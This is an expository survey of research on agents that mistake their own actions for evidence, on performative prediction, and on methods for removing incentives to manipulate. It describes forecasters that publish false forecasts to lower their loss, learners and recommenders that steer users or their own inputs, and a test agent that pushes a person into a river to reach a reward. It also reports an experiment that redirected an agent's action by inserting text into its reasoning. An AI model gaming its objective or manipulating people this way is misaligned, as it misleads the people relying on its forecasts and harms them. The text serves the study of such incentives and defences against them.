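Ortega and colleagues also simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. An expert knows which arm is best but pulls it only 60% of the time, and pulls each other arm 10% of the time. The agent has a model of this expert but doesn't know which arm is best. Suppose the agent begins by pulling arm 3.

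| Belief that arm 3 is best | Own pull treated as evidence | Own pull treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| After the pull, before the result | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| After a payout | 0.818 | 0.429 |
| After no payout | 0.333 | 0.077 |

If arm 3 pays nothing, the agent that treats its own pull as evidence still becomes more confident in arm 3. The pull multiplies the odds of arm 3 over any other arm by six, and the missing payout divides them by only three. Each failure therefore doubles the odds, so the agent can keep pulling a bad arm forever while growing more certain of it.

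The simulations show the same pattern. Ortega and colleagues printed three runs of 20 pulls for each method, with arm 1 always the best. Of the three agents that treated their actions as evidence, one pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, another spent most of its run on arm 2, and the third settled on arm 1. The three that treated their actions as interventions tried more arms at first, but over the last five rounds they chose arm 1 in 14 of 15 pulls. Six short runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic in the table explains the results.

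The rule that these agents followed is older. Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, called it the Bayesian control rule. The agent starts with several "operation modes", each of which pairs a hypothesis about the environment with a policy suited to it. Their paper *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) writes out the update:

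P(mode | history) ∝ P(mode) × product over past steps of P(observation | mode, earlier events, action).

The product contains the probabilities of the observations but not those of the actions. To act, the agent can draw a mode at random from this posterior and follow that mode's policy for the next step. This is equivalent to Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis in proportion to its probability and acts as if it were true.

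Ortega and Braun proved that such an agent settles on the right mode under two conditions. The first is boundedness, which is related to ergodicity and roughly means that early events don't cut the agent off from later evidence. The second is consistency, which means that hypotheses the agent can't tell apart must imply the same policy. They stress that this problem differs from finding the plan with the highest expected reward. The agent explores because it is unsure which mode is right. Unlike an experimental designer, it never calculates what it would learn from a particular action.

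### When the problem disappears

Self-delusion requires a hidden common cause, something the agent can't see that influenced both the expert's actions and the observations. Without one, conditioning and intervening give the same answer.

The heated room with a previous owner shows the difference. Suppose one night in five is very cold, and the owner ran the heater on 90% of those nights and 10% of the others. Someone who sees in the records that the heater was on should conclude that the night was very cold with probability 0.69. If the agent switches on the heater itself and reasons the same way, it will conclude without evidence that the night is probably very cold. But if it can read an outdoor thermometer as accurate as the one the owner used, it already knows whether the night is very cold, and the state of the heater adds no information.

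A full view isn't always necessary. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the observations soon reveal the hidden fact, and they think this is common in practice. The danger is greatest when observations are ambiguous and the agent can't gather more.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) measures the delusion as the KL divergence of the informed expert's policy from the policy that a model learns without seeing the hidden state. This is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, for the two boxes and 0.382 nats for the slot machine. It is also the average amount of information an onlooker would gain from seeing the expert's first action. An agent that treats its own action as evidence updates as if it had gained this information, although it has gained none.

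Requesting a particular result, as in return conditioning, can cause the same error. Ortega and colleagues count choosing a goal as an action, so conditioning on the goal can give the agent false information about its task. An agent asked for a prize may infer that it is in an environment where prizes are easy to get.

### Language models

A language model predicts the next word from the words so far. In a conversation, the user wrote some of those words and the model wrote the rest, but a plain text history does not distinguish them. Suppose a user supplies the first and third words of a sentence and the model supplies the second. According to Ortega and colleagues, the first and third words are evidence about what the user knows or wants. The second is an intervention, so the model should not treat it as evidence about the user, though it still needs that word to interpret the third.

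Their paper opens with an imagined conversation in which a restaurant's AI guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it twice, but it repeats the guess each time the customer asks again. They also warn that if a model's output ends up in its training data, further training will confirm the model's earlier guesses.

A designer can train an agent not to treat its own actions as evidence about hidden facts if an expert who knows those facts is available during training. At each step, the agent predicts what the expert would do, then samples its own action and adds it to the history. The expert then reveals the right action, and training raises the probability of that action. This works because training never rewards the agent for predicting its own actions.

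Recorded demonstrations can't replace the expert in general. Once the agent's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. Another recording that begins with the agent's action may come from a case with different hidden facts. More data doesn't solve this, and Ortega and colleagues left it as an open problem. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* suggests that a mixed approach could work better. A model can learn the structure of a task from a large set of recordings, which takes most of the data, and a designer can then remove the delusion with a little further training online.

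*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) offers some indirect evidence about recent systems. The researchers interrupted an agent's written reasoning about a task on a grid and inserted a sentence that described a supposed second look at the grid and gave the agent's second choice as the correct move. They then made the agent act immediately. In the 201 cases where the inserted move differed from the one the agent had eventually made, the results depended on how strongly the agent had favoured its eventual move when it was interrupted.

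| Probability of the eventual move before the insertion | Agent switched to the inserted move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90% |
| 0.95 or higher | 62.5% |

The researchers also inserted neutral sentences of a similar form as controls, and the results indicated that the content of the sentence mattered more than the interruption. The agent therefore gave great weight to a statement in its reasoning that did not come from inspecting the grid. If it had written such a sentence by chance, it might well have followed it in the same way.

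This is not quite self-delusion as Ortega and colleagues define it, because the researchers wrote the sentence and the agent had no way of knowing that. An agent also has good reason to rely on its earlier reasoning when that reasoning came from studying the grid, just as people rely on their notes. A direct test would be to hide a fact from the agent, let it guess, and compare its later confidence in the guess with its confidence when an informed person had supplied the same words.

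## Forecasts that change what they forecast, and reasons to ignore one's influence

Unlike a weather forecast, a newspaper's forecast of a bank run can affect what it predicts, by prompting customers to withdraw their money. Like the agent with the heater, the newspaper then influences the inputs it will receive. By the argument so far, it should take that influence into account, but then it may get a better score by publishing a forecast it knows is false.

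The early theory of scoring forecasts assumed that forecasters cannot influence the events they predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points to a 1956 paper by McCarthy that makes this assumption explicit. Economists had already been arguing about such influence for decades. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern claimed that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954, Herbert Simon, as well as Grunberg and Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that some forecasts remain correct after publication. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, notes that these proofs did not show how to find such a forecast.

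### Stable and optimal forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that rates an applicant as risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on that model's predictions. The performative risk is

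PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. To find it, a designer has to consider how each candidate would change the data. A model θ* is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that θ* itself produces:

θ* minimises the average of loss(z; θ) over θ, with z drawn from D(θ*).

Here the data stay fixed while models are compared. Retraining also treats the data as fixed at each step. A company collects data under its current model, fits the best model to those data, deploys it and repeats. If the process settles, it settles on a stable model. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) compares optimal and stable models to equilibria in game theory. An optimal model corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a move and anticipates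 the response, and a stable model to a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's choice is best given the other's.

### A forecast that scores better by being false

Suppose a published forecast q makes an event happen with probability 0.2 + 0.5q. The forecaster's loss is the squared difference between q and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected loss is

(0.2 + 0.5q)(1 − q)² + (0.8 − 0.5q)q² = 0.2 + 0.1q.

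A forecaster that treats the event's probability as fixed does best to announce that probability. The only forecast that remains correct after publication, called the stable forecast, is 0.4, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. A forecaster that takes its influence into account will instead announce 0, because the loss rises with q.

| Forecast | Real probability | Squared error of the forecast | Variance of the outcome | Expected loss |
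|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The expected loss is the sum of the two columns before it. An observer can ignore a variance it cannot change, just as it could drop the entropy of its inputs from the joint divergence. This forecaster can change the variance, so it accepts a squared error of 0.04 to reduce the variance by 0.08. If its loss were the squared error of the forecast alone, it would announce 0.4 even if it took its influence into account. But nobody can calculate that error from a forecast and a single outcome, because it depends on the real probability. A logarithmic score would also lead the forecaster to make an inaccurate forecast, announcing 0.176 when the event would then have a probability of 0.288.

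The example is consistent with the argument about the heater. The forecaster that announces 0 has correctly worked out how to minimise its loss, and it would have missed the best way to do so if it had treated the event as fixed. The argument shows how an agent can reach its target, but it doesn't imply that every system should pursue its target through every channel. The person with the heater wants the agent to change the temperature. Someone who asks for a forecast usually wants to know what will happen, and the squared error is only a way to measure how well the forecaster has told them.

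### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model under three conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least some amount γ as the model changes.
- The loss is smooth, which means that its slope changes by at most β times any change in the model or the data.
- The data respond weakly to the model. A change of size d in the parameters moves the data distribution by at most εd, where ε is less than γ/β. (The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least total movement of probability that turns one into the other.)

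Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, and ε is 0.5 in the worked example, so the distance halves each time. From a starting forecast of 0, retraining gives 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on towards 0.4. Each new forecast fits the latest data better than the previous one, but the expected loss after publication rises from 0.20 to 0.22, then 0.23, and so on towards 0.24.

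Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L measures how strongly the loss depends on the data. In the worked example, the bound is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.4. Because forecasts range from 0 to 1, the bound is weak unless the influence is small.

Without the three conditions, retraining may never settle. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever, and no stable forecast exists. Such jumps in the outcome occur in practice when people act on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, mention schools in Wisconsin that give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. The pupils' real chance of graduating jumps at the threshold.

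Farina and Perdomo showed that a learner can still reach stability if it mixes several models at random. Their result holds however people respond to the predictions, and it applies to any no-regret learner, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best single choice in hindsight. In the alternating example, a learner that retrains on all its past data instead of the latest batch would forecast 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and so on. In the long run, about half the outcomes are 1, and no single forecast does better than this mixture on those data. The mixture stops the runaway feedback, but every forecast in it is wrong about the outcome it produces. For example, announcing 0.4 makes the outcome certain to be 1.

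A stable forecast can be the worst one available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which methods for finding stable points converge to the point with the highest performative risk. The same happens when announcing a forecast q makes the event's probability 0.1 + 0.8q. Retraining leads to a forecast of 0.5, which matches the event's probability but has the highest loss of any forecast, 0.25. Announcing either 0 or 1 gives a loss of 0.10. Perdomo proved that a learner can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently when its forecasts affect only the outcomes, but that such forecasts may explain none of the variation in those outcomes.

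Designers still have practical reasons to prefer stability. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a stable model is easier to certify than an optimal one, and the main methods for finding a stable model require only retraining. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes tools for finding stable points as relatively mature and tools for finding optimal points as scarce. It leaves open which natural conditions would make stable and optimal points coincide.

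### Rewarding honest forecasts

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, asked whether a different scoring rule could remove the incentive to mislead. They count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is public. For squared error, they proved that the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most half the slope of the line relating the real probability to the forecast. The worked example belongs to a family of cases they tested, in which the real probability rises linearly with the forecast, with a slope between 0 and 1. In that example, the limit is 0.25 and the forecast of 0 is wrong by 0.2. In 948 simulations with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the distribution it produced.

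For an event with two outcomes, a designer can make the error as small as desired, but only with a scoring rule whose stakes are exponentially higher for some probabilities than for others. A model trained with such a rule might forecast well near 2/3 and badly near 1/2. For three or more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength. Earlier, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructed a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but only for two outcomes and a particular model of influence.

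Oesterheld and colleagues therefore suggested changing how the predictor optimises. It should hold the distribution of outcomes fixed at whatever its last forecast produced, choose the best forecast for that distribution, and repeat. This is retraining again, and when it converges, the forecast is honest. Because the predictor treats the distribution as fixed, it has no reason to steer outcomes, just as the heater agent had no reason to act under the same assumption. The predictor still has to learn how its forecasts affect outcomes, or it would never find 0.4, but it can't choose a forecast in order to bring about a particular outcome.

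A forecaster could instead give a separate prediction for each action that people might take. This resembles the heater agent's forecast for each policy, but it gives the forecaster a new way to influence which action people choose. In an example by Othman and Sandholm, action A succeeds half the time and action B a quarter of the time, and a manager chooses whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the manager chooses A and the forecaster's expected logarithmic score is −0.693. If the forecaster claims that A succeeds only 20% of the time, the manager chooses B, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.562.

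*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) solves this by giving each of several forecasters its own score minus the average score of the others. Steering the manager towards a predictable action raises everyone's score equally, so no forecaster gains from it. Hudson proved that the manager then picks the best action in equilibrium if all the forecasters know the true probabilities. The same idea works in the example with the published forecast. If two forecasters are scored this way and the public responds to their average, each does best to announce 0.4, whatever the other announces.

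Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Without competition, the models learned to steer the decision-maker's choice, and the decision-maker's utility stopped improving early, whereas it kept rising with competition. When a model had already learned to steer, making two different predictions from that model compete removed the behavior faster than training it without any influence on the choice. Both predictions came from one model here, which makes the assumption of shared information easier to meet than when separate experts compete.

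### Learners that discover their influence

Ordinary training adjusts a model to fit data that already exist, so it's unclear how a predictor would learn to use its influence. Hudson lists several ways this could happen. The model might search through possible forecasts and compare their expected scores, or economic competition might favour products that steer their users. A model trained only on historical data might also generalise badly once it has influence, and developers might adopt training methods that don't rely on gradients.

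*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested an early version of the selection problem. The paper calls an incentive present if a behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner doesn't learn that behaviour more often than chance, even with ample capacity and training. In one test, a learner repeatedly chose between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating reduced its immediate reward by 0.5 but increased its reward on the next step by 1. The learner's objective was to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should always have defected.

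Ordinary learners passed the test, but learners often cooperated when population-based training was added with large populations. This method trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner's training goal had not changed, but selection between learners favoured those that had improved their own future inputs.

Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, also failed in three of five runs without any such selection. The learner usually repeated its last action, so its experience consisted mostly of cooperating after cooperating (reward 0) and defecting after defecting (reward −0.5). This made cooperation look better for the immediate reward than it was, because the estimates included the effect of the state that was correlated with each action.

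To remove the incentive, Krueger and colleagues moved learners between copies of the environment, so that a different learner received the benefit of each investment. This "context swapping" reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the ordinary learners, though cooperation remained as high as 20% in some small populations. Context swapping did not work in a simulated news recommender, where showing users articles on a topic increased their interest in it. There, population-based training produced accurate recommendations sooner but also changed users' interests more.

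### Excluding a channel of influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, showed that context swapping is a restricted version of a more general method. A designer first identifies the "delicate" parts of the environment, where it is hard to specify a reward and deliberate influence can easily do harm. A user's political beliefs are an example. The designer then scores each action as

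utility(action, delicate part as it would develop after a default action).

The action can still earn reward through the rest of the environment, but the agent has no incentive to change the delicate part. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains that an agent has this kind of incentive when its utility would depend on how its decision influences one variable, if it could choose that influence separately from the decision's other effects.

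In one test, an agent had to reach an ice-cream before it melted. A long path gave a reward of 1, while a short one gave 10, but a person blocked it. A standard agent pushed the person into a river and took the short path. An agent whose objective excluded its influence on the person's position had no reason to push them, so it took the long path. It could still respond to the person's position, and it took the short path if the person had ended up in the river by accident.

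The loss of performance is deliberate here, but excluding an influence that the designer wants can be a mistake. Krueger and colleagues mention a collision warning, which is meant to prevent the collisions it predicts. The method also doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. Suppose the event in the worked example has a probability of 0.2 if the forecaster says nothing. With silence as the default action, the forecaster announces 0.2, and publishing that forecast raises the probability to 0.3. The forecast is then wrong, even though the forecaster has no incentive to steer the outcome.

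The designer also needs to know what would have happened after the default action. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt explain that experiments alone generally can't reveal this beyond a single time step, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, apply a similar restriction to the whole training process. Their proposed predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and developers may not reward it or choose between versions of it based on the effects of its published predictions. It may still predict those effects by treating its own output as an intervention. An earlier paper on the same programme, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), gives one reason for the restriction. A system that maximised the long-term accuracy of its predictions might try to make the world more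 predictable, like the agent in the dark room.

Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is useful only if dangerous predictors are rare at every level of training loss and training does not favour them. Bengio and colleagues argue that both conditions are plausible, but they report no trained system that would test this.

### Several self-consistent forecasts

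Even an honest predictor may have to choose between futures. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a forecast p of a bank run makes the run happen with probability

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all remain correct after publication. Retraining leads to 0.1 from any forecast below 0.6 and to 0.9 from any forecast above 0.6, so an arbitrary starting point can decide whether the bank is likely to fail. A forecaster that used its influence to minimise squared error would do worse for the bank's customers. It would forecast a run with probability 1, which would make the actual probability 0.946 and the forecaster's expected squared error 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 0.1 or 0.9.

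Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between self-consistent forecasts to separate code that follows explicit rules, which people can audit. If no forecast is fully self-consistent, the code can pick one that nearly is. Somebody still has to decide which future the rules should favour.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, wants to remove the choice. He rejects the simpler solution of asking what would happen if nobody read the answer, because somebody will read it. Instead, the predictor would report the smallest set of probabilities that contains exactly those that could result if readers acted on the whole set or any part of it. Heitzig proves that such a smallest set always exists. In the version that reports intervals, under a mild assumption about how people respond, the interval runs from the probability without any forecast to the value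 that repeated forecasting would reach.

If the event in the worked example has a probability of 0.2 when the predictor says nothing, the predictor would report "between 0.2 and 0.4". This is less precise than the honest forecast of 0.4, even though 0.4 is the only self-consistent forecast. In the bank example, the interval may leave out other self-consistent forecasts, so Heitzig also defines a version that includes them all. The method also requires the predictor to know how people would respond to every possible answer, which is much harder than predicting their response to one.

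### Influence that remains

An agent can still influence something after its incentive to do so is removed. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt repeated the recommender simulation with users' preferences excluded from the objective. Preferences still drifted, though more slowly, and the recommender lost little accuracy. Even random recommendations changed preferences, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Context swapping slowed the drift at first, but it eventually made the recommender more accurate, which increased the drift. The researchers conclude that their method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They consider this hard to prove.

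An experiment with people shows a similar effect. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants chose whether to take one box or two in each of five rounds. After each round, they saw the AI's prediction, their choice and their winnings. The AI made the same prediction every time and never learned from the results. When that prediction was two boxes, its accuracy rose significantly because people changed their behaviour. When it was one box, its accuracy stayed about the same. The researchers warn that people who see only the rising accuracy may think the AI is getting better at predicting them.
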